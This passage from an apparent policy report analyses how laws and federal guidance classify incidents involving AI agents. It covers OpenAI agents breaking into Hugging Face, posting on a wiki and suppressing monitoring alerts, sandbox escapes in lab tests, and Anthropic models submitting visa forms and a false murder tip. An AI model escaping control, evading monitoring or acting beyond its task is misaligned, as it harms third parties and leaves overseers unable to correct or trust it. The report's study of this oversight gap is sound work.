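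AI-related reports therefore rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 with Amazon's scans included, and sixfold without them. The sixfold figure could be too low. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and it is unclear whether these are part of that year's 67,000. If they are, removing Amazon's reports from both years gives a rise from about 36,000 to 400,000, or 11-fold. Part of any of these increases could come from AI companies reporting more, rather than from more abuse.

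The label also misses material that AI did make. Between January 2023 and December 2025, companies flagged just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, about 14 times as many.

The 11,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the common explanation of what Amazon did. Pfefferkorn assumed that Amazon had ticked the AI box 380,000 times in six months, which would have produced far more than 11,000 flags. NCMEC later told her that Amazon's reports hadn't included the files. NCMEC may have counted the reports as AI-related because they came from an account called Amazon AI Services, or it may have left them out of the 11,000. In the first case, the account's name was the main cause of the 2025 jump, not the checkbox.

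### Who should have prevented the confusion

Pfefferkorn holds both organisations responsible, but blames the design of the form first. NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies meant different things by the tag, and it published the totals without explaining this. NCMEC replied that it is modernising its systems to allow more detailed reports, but that the quality of a report depends on the information a company chooses to give. Amazon's case supports that reply. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* cites NCMEC's finding that law enforcement could act on none of the 1.1 million reports because they gave no location or suspect. An Amazon representative reportedly told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep such information.

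Still, even without a new form, NCMEC could have told the public in July 2025 that three-quarters of its AI-related reports came from one company's scans, or that it didn't yet know what those reports meant.

### What an extra field would have to ask

A yes-or-no question about AI wouldn't be enough on the FDA's form. TruDi's manufacturer could answer "yes" on every report since 2021 without telling anyone whether the AI had failed. The form would need four short questions, each with "unknown" as a possible answer:

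- Did the version in use contain a function that had learned from data, and which one?
- Was that function running at the time?
- What did it produce, and what would have been correct?
- Did anyone act on its output?

For TruDi, the third answer would show whether the route was badly planned or the instrument was displayed wrongly. The manufacturer can best answer the first question and the hospital the last, so a form filled in by only one of them would often be incomplete. Babic and colleagues also want manufacturers to report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. That would help with errors that show up only across many patients, especially if manufacturers also reported how often the device had been used.

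NCMEC's form already has a tag for AI, but it needs a more precise question about what the AI did. The options could be that the AI made the file, altered an existing one, received a request for abuse material, took part in a chat, or played no part because the company found the file in training data. "Unknown" should be an option here too. Amazon's reports would all have been marked as training data, so newspapers would not have mistaken them for reports of AI-generated images.

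The specification that Boostport's package follows already includes a second question, whether anyone at the company has looked at the file, but answering it is optional. If NCMEC had made it compulsory, the public might have learned about the unchecked matches months earlier. Amazon changed its reports under pressure from Congress before any new field required it to. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people confirm each match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its web address.

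## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the laws on frontier models

In July 2026, during an evaluation, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Other OpenAI agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. (An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.)

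The break-in clearly involved AI, whereas people had to ask whether Robodebt and TruDi did. Even so, California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in under SB 53, the first US law on frontier models. The law covers OpenAI's most powerful models, but it requires companies to report only four kinds of event.

### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model creates systemic risk.

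A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model learns from. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25.

The model's training compute is above the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. California's law, SB 53, also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the developer used another 7 × 10^25 operations for these, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26, and the model would become a frontier model under SB 53.

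A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model using that much computation. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

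### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

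The second and fourth depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
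- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the wording of the clause defining this kind determines whether a company must report an event before it has hurt anyone.

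### Both events under the four tests

The table applies the text of SB 53 to public accounts of the two events. The answers are inferences from the text, not official decisions.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face break-in | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights, with death or injury | No, since there was no reported injury | No, for the same reason |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not, because the harm was too small | No |
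| Loss of control, with death or injury | No, since there was no reported injury | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable, but probably not | Probably not |

The California Attorney General's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face by autonomous agents over which OpenAI had lost control. That fits two of the three kinds of conduct listed in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen data or code could count toward the $1 billion threshold, but public accounts of the break-in don't suggest losses near that size.

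A lawyer could argue for a broader reading, in which any harm qualifies if it came from an event that might have been catastrophic. The words "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" just about allow this. But a risk of more than 50 casualties normally materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, and the broader reading would leave the thresholds with little effect.

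The fourth test is harder to apply because OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes what OpenAI was running as a security evaluation. Such an evaluation is designed to find out whether models can attack computers, not whether they will trick the people running it.

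OpenAI planned to run the test in isolation, which would be hard to reconcile with an argument that getting past controls was one of the skills it wanted to measure. The exception presumably exists so that laboratories don't have to report every result from deliberate tests of deception, but Hugging Face was not a planned part of such a test.

The law's requirement of deception is the more likely reason that the break-in doesn't count. An agent can get round its developer's controls without deceiving anybody. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. These allegations describe poor monitoring by the company more than deception by its models. Evidence that the agents had disguised what they were doing would change this conclusion.

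The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. This would probably be the easiest part to prove, because agents that can break into one company without being told to could plausibly do far more damage elsewhere.

The same reasoning gives a clearer result for the wiki. A developer may not notice its agents leaving messages on an outside website, but posting on a public site is not in itself deceptive, and it is hard to see how it would demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

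Under the deception test, a model that successfully deceives its developer triggers no report, because the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead both testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

### What the state decided

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Politico had already reported in August that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure and enforcement rules. Constantin (2026) cites that report in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* and adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. None of these events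 triggered the law.

The state's conclusion is an official view of how the reporting rule applies to one event, and a court could disagree. The conclusion also doesn't cover the wiki event, and the argument for excluding that event is based only on the text.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the state's interpretation, the break-in at Hugging Face won't be among them. The first report could show zero incidents for a year in which three leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests.

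That reader couldn't check the total either, because SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law. A later disclosure fits the fourth test better than the break-in does. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents deployed for internal work are not in an evaluation, and suppressing an alert subverts monitoring. If the agents did this, rather than merely being capable of it, the remaining questions would be whether it was deceptive and whether it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because of the exemption, the public can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report.

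### The same events under other laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would give the same result as SB 53. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The break-in did no reported harm on that scale. The final version lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to more than 50 and covers a single death if loss of control caused it, but neither change would cover a break-in that injured nobody.

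Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups it with the other two laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require large developers to have independent audits every year starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might discover an event like the wiki even if no rule required the company to report it.

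Neither New York nor Illinois could have required a report of the July break-in, because both states' laws take effect in January 2027. If agents did the same thing after that, New York would not require a report either, based on California's definition. Illinois might not require one, but that is only a reasonable guess based on how closely its law resembles California's SB 53.

The break-in is more likely to count under the EU's AI Act. One could argue that it caused two of the four harms in the Act's definition of a "serious incident": serious harm to property, and infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The second could apply if the agents had exposed many people's personal data. OpenAI's notification to the EU doesn't prove that the break-in counts, because a company can send one as a precaution.

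Hennis thinks harm to property is the only kind that could be argued in the wiki case, and that unwanted posts on a dormant site fall far short of serious damage. He says this is his own inference, not a regulator's ruling, though he finds it hard to imagine a regulator disagreeing.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. In its statement, OpenAI said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Hennis agrees that there is no standard for this kind of event, but points out that the EU has had reporting rules since 2024, which apply only to more serious harm.

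| Law | In force in July 2026? | Break-in | Wiki | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | The state's view for the break-in; inference for the wiki |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Not reportable | Not reportable | Start date |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Not reportable | Not reportable | Start date |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Arguable | Almost certainly not reportable | Inference; OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in |

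US federal guidance from October 2026 has a category that fits both events more closely, the "control incident", which doesn't require deaths or billion-dollar losses. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

### Was it a mistake to narrow the law?

SB 53 succeeded a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. In its analysis, a California Assembly committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

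State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the narrowing was a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Limiting SB 53 to developers with high revenue made no difference to the Hugging Face case. An earlier California Assembly analysis of the bill proposed a threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. OpenAI is far above both figures. If Wiener is right about this event, the law must have missed the break-in because its list of reportable incidents is short.

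### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, a month after announcing the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier.

OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

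SB 53 already covers some undeployed models. Developers must state in an incident report whether the incident was associated with internal use, which would be pointless if the law covered only released models. But it defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A model that had used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations arguably wouldn't be a frontier model yet, however capable it was. OpenAI's change would extend the law to such models.

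The change would matter more for its effect on the harm test. OpenAI's wording sets no minimum number of casualties or minimum loss, and the word "could" covers near misses. The break-in would count, but the wiki incident probably wouldn't, since leaving messages on a public site doesn't compromise anyone's confidential information.

OpenAI's definition would also exclude an attack on the developer itself, because no third party would be involved. The state's complaint describes such an attack, in which a group of OpenAI's experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company's proposed cybersecurity requirements might make such an attack less likely, but if one happened, it still wouldn't count as a serious incident under this definition.

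*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a less generous explanation for the request. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, argues that OpenAI is large enough to absorb the cost of new security rules, while its competitors may not be. OpenAI says that its improved safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI could have both motives, but the proposal is better judged by which events it would cover, and it would cover more than the present law does.

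### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found another way to pursue OpenAI. In September, his office subpoenaed the company over the incidents, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports. Bonta's office sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The title page of the complaint cites two state laws, but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unfair competition, including unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. Neither law depends on how much computation went into a model or on whether more than 50 people were hurt.

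Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate protection. According to Boone, he argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance because of the risk to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and he is also seeking civil penalties.

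The state therefore holds both that the break-in was below the threshold for a report and that the practices behind it endangered the public. Both can be true because SB 53's reporting rule mostly requires harm that has happened, while a nuisance claim can rest on danger.

In its complaint, the state also blames the break-in more on the company than on its AI. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Graycar and Masters made a similar argument about Robodebt. In OpenAI's case, though, the AI is still part of the explanation, because the state accuses the company of failing to contain software that did things nobody had told it to do.

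OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these incidents. The attorney general says that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Under a broader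 reporting rule, his office might have received a basic account of each incident without subpoenas.

SB 53 could still affect OpenAI in other ways. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company may have broken the law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The duty to publish these assessments applies whether or not an incident has occurred.

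### Should computation decide which models count?

The Hugging Face case exposed a gap in the list of incidents, but critics of frontier laws also object to which models the laws cover. Matias and Zhang, who study technology and society, argue that thresholds based on computation can't account for agents. The damage an agent can do depends partly on its tools, where it is deployed and how much it does without supervision. A smaller model with access to a company's payment system may be more dangerous than a frontier model that can only answer questions.

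Matias and Zhang consider another event from the summer of 2026 more concerning than OpenAI's. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one device to the next. No large developer would need to be involved. Matias and Zhang want laws to classify risk by autonomy, deployment context and tool use instead.

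Open models, which anyone can download and run, create a further problem. Suppose an agent in a hospital ignores its limits and turns off a patient's treatment, and everybody agrees that this loss of control caused the patient's death. Whether anyone has to report it under SB 53 depends on facts that the patient's family could not know.

| Model behind the agent | Must anyone report the death? |
|---|---|
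| 2 × 10^26 operations, run by a developer with $5 billion in revenue | Yes, the developer |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, run by a developer with $50 million in revenue | Yes, the developer |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, downloaded and run by the hospital | Only the developer, and only if it finds out |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, run by anyone | No |

In the third row, the hospital isn't a frontier developer because it didn't train the model. The company that trained it can't see what happens on the hospital's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that uses it, much as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do.

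The patient's death in the last row is equally serious, but because the model falls below the computation threshold, the death would not enter California's official count unless someone reported it voluntarily. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models but does not require it.

### The case for a narrow class

California's legislators knew that SB 53 left out smaller models. In the bill's findings, they wrote that they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

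A computation threshold lets a company work out whether the law covers it before it starts training. Autonomy and tool use are much harder to determine in advance, because the same model might draft letters for one customer and manage servers for another, and a customer can give it a new tool in an afternoon. A law based on those criteria could cover thousands of businesses, many of which would not know they were covered.

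AEI similarly argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A law that makes the leading companies produce evidence could help legislators write better rules later.

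This defence works only if the evidence reaches the government, and the Hugging Face case suggests that much of it may not. The Carnegie report, published in November, recommends that California make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also says that the state must decide which companies to cover and how to sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones. Sorting becomes harder if the law covers more companies, because an office that receives thousands of reports about minor agent errors could overlook one about a serious escape.

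Limiting SB 53 to a narrow class of developers is easier to justify for its ongoing duties than for its incident reports. Writing and maintaining a safety framework costs a small company money every year, even if nothing goes wrong, while reporting a death costs money only when one occurs. Monitoring for incidents also costs something, but a rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would not require a small developer to watch every conversation. California could therefore keep its $500 million threshold for frameworks and require a much wider group of developers to report the most serious incidents.

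SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply, whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The act doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the break-in at Hugging Face.

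## How laboratories and US agencies count incidents caused by agents

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the two companies' models, according to unnamed sources cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, on the news site Axios. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published six reports on its models' misbehaviour.

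### What the tens of thousands were

The Axios headline calls them security incidents, but the article describes a wider set of cases, in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These steps included escaping a sandbox (a closed-off test environment), setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. The count includes failed attempts, and it covers both real-world use and tests, including tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, though investigations were continuing and the sources said the total could grow.

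The public trackers would leave out most of this list, because the figure is closer to a count of warning signs than of harmful events. A failed escape from a sandbox harms no one, and the AI Incident Database presumes that errors confined to testing are out of scope.

The count also depends heavily on how much the companies test. Mills reports that Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a model misbehaves in 4% of 500,000 runs, the company counts 20,000 incidents. If it doubles its testing, it will count about 40,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A company could also halve its count by testing half as much, without making anyone safer.

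Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. Anthropic had designed those tests to make the task impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Still, some of the incidents affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The company paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

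For OpenAI alone, there are at least three counts: six published reports, more than 80 losses of control during testing that the company acknowledged to California's attorney general, and an unknown share of the tens of thousands. These counts don't contradict each other. The six reports cover more than six events. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), one report covers 27 occasions on which an unreleased model wrote itself improper instructions, such as to ignore messages from its developer. Another covers two uploads of files to public websites, three months apart.

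### How OpenAI decides what to publish

On 5 September, after news that its agents had used a German wiki, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the post. Misalignment here means a model pursuing something its developers or users did not intend.

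A property is a tendency, such as the 1.5% escape rate, and developers already published many of these in system cards and research papers. An incident is a specific occasion when the tendency had an effect. A company can therefore fully disclose a behaviour as a percentage without anyone outside learning of an individual case. The wiki episode seems to have stayed private this way. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw the episode as another example of misalignment already described in its research on its coding agents. The company had put a different event through its ordinary security process and disclosed it the next day.

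Anthropic similarly distinguishes incidents by severity. In its September review of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it considered the new cases more serious than the forms of the same behaviour described in earlier system cards.

OpenAI published its rules on 16 September as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

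- "ready for disclosure", with a public report within six business days;
- "minor investigation", with a report within 12 business days;
- "larger investigation", which takes longer and generally applies to complex cases involving third parties.

Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled. OpenAI says it favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details.

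The rules are a real improvement on having none, but the cases that matter most to outsiders will tend to be on the slowest track. Some of that delay is justified, because publishing a weakness in somebody else's website before its owner has fixed it would expose the site to attack. The framework is voluntary. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that the present ones leave a lot to judgement.

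OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. Both can be true if staff noticed some of the behaviour long after it happened, but then a chart of incidents by date of discovery would differ from one by date of occurrence.

### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, with a definition that any developer could use. The guidance defines an agent in much the usual way, as a system, typically a generative model equipped with tools, that acts by itself towards a set goal.

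A control incident must have four features:

1. One or more agents took an action.
2. The action was significant.
3. It was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.
4. It compromised a policy, control or security measure that the operator had imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or to keep humans in oversight.

The event can happen during development, evaluation or use. It "may or may not affect an external party", so it can count even if nobody is harmed.

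Under the federal definition, a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. In earlier sections, a near miss was an event that almost caused harm. If an agent escapes its sandbox, reaches the internet and does no damage, Wei and Heim would call that a near miss, or perhaps something less. Under the federal definition, it is a control incident, and a failed escape would be a near miss.

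This definition would exclude many of the tens of thousands of laboratory incidents. Failed attempts are near misses at most. If a tester orders a model to attack its own sandbox, the action is instructed. The tests that Opus 5.5 could finish only by escaping are harder to classify, because they tempted the model to escape without directing it to. Under a literal reading of the definition, a successful escape in such a test would count if it was significant. California's SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but the federal definition does not.

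The number of incidents counted will depend heavily on the word "significant", which the definition doesn't explain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. That compromised a control, and presumably nobody told Claude to do it, but it is unclear whether it was significant. A company that decides such behaviour is significant could report many more control incidents than a competitor that doesn't. The guidance lists severity scores as future work.

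Most of OpenAI's six reports fit the definition reasonably well. In one very clear case, agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files. In another, a model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys and later made up earnings data it couldn't find. The search is easier to count as an incident than the made-up data, which is a bad answer but doesn't require any control to have failed.

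### Why harm is not required, and attackers are left out

The federal category doesn't require harm, which suits engineers because they can learn as much from an escape that hurt nobody as from one that did. This is also why the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki episode fit the category much better than they fit SB 53. But the total can't be used to measure damage, since it includes harmless incidents.

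The second choice concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. If the agent follows them, then under a footnote in the guidance its actions count as instructed and are "therefore not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, defends the distinction between events in which somebody is trying to make the system misbehave and events in which nobody told it to do what it did.

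This distinction makes sense for engineers because the remedies differ, but it is less suited to customers. If a customer's agent sent her bank details to a thief, her loss would not appear in a count of control incidents, even if the developer had defended the agent poorly against attack. Some cases will also be mixed. For example, an attacker might ask for one file, and the agent might break into a second server on its own initiative to get it. It is unclear from the footnote whether that second step counts as instructed.

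The guidance also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so adding the totals for the two categories would count it twice.

Other parts of the US government use wider categories. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and is looking at hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that exceed their limits. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If the task force's reporting process keeps that scope, its total will not be comparable with a count of control incidents.

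### "Super intelligence" in place of AI

The federal documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else uses AI. The guidance's list of definitions has only three entries, which in full are "SI agent", "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss". None of them defines super intelligence, and the entry for SI agents describes them as "SI systems" with certain abilities.

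The agencies clearly don't intend "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense of a system far more capable than any human. Under that meaning, the definition might cover nothing that happened in 2026. Hoefer treats the phrase as the administration's terminology and applies the definition to Anthropic's current models.

The term "SI incident" is broader still. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) uses it for both cyberattacks on SI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A successful prompt injection could therefore be an SI incident without being an SI control incident.

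### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's October report includes two episodes that are good tests of these definitions because neither seems to have done much harm. In the first, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. The department had processed none of them when the episode came to light.

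This is almost certainly a control incident, because the task was limited to the practice form and the model went past it without being told to. Hoefer reaches much the same conclusion.

The episode is not an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. The definition covers only laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, so false applications would not qualify merely by breaking the law. The episode is better classed as a hazard, because a false application, if processed, could plausibly have interfered with a real person's.

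It is harder to predict whether the AI Incident Database would count this episode as an incident. The database excludes errors that stay inside testing, but these errors reached a government website. Its editors would still need to find a harm or a credible near harm. If the department's system would have rejected incomplete forms anyway, a safeguard was working as designed, and the episode looks more like an "issue". The case for an incident is stronger if only Anthropic's discovery stopped an official from spending a week on the forms.

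### A false tip about a murder

In the second episode, Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the vaguer task of generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. It used a public website for sharing information about unsolved killings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

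The writer of the message claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the website contained no description of the killer. Police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

Whether the model exceeded its instructions is debatable. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". A developer could argue that Claude did what it was told and that a person had written the task badly.

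The federal definition probably covers the tip anyway, because it includes implicit policies. No sensible operator wants its software to lie to the police about a murder, and Anthropic classes the event as submitting a sensitive form when Claude should not have. The guidance also gives unauthorised communications with external parties as an example of a control incident outside cybersecurity. But if "implicit" covers everything an operator would have forbidden had they thought of it, nearly any unwelcome action becomes a control incident.

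Under the OECD's definitions, this is another hazard, because a detective who believed the tip might have questioned an innocent person. Police told reporters that such cases involve grieving families, but no one has reported that this tip affected a family.

The AI Incident Database's rules support including this case more strongly than the visa forms case. Its guide counts a lawyer's invented citations once they enter a court's work, and here an invented sighting entered a police department's work. The spam marking came from outside Anthropic's system, so it doesn't show the AI's own safeguards working. An editor could reasonably call the case a near harm.

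Anthropic noticed the tip only in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police called the delay unacceptable. OpenAI's deadlines would not have prevented most of the delay, because they can start only after someone flags a case. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

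### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt outside the laboratories to separate failures by agents from other events that involve AI. It covers events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates.

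The registry includes an event only if the researchers could retrieve a source and quote a passage from it that establishes what happened. The event must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and non-generative software that decides eligibility. It would therefore exclude the Dutch tax authority's risk model, even though the model counts as AI under most definitions.

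Being in the registry doesn't make an event an agent's failure. Each record also has a causal role:

| Role | Records |
|---|---|
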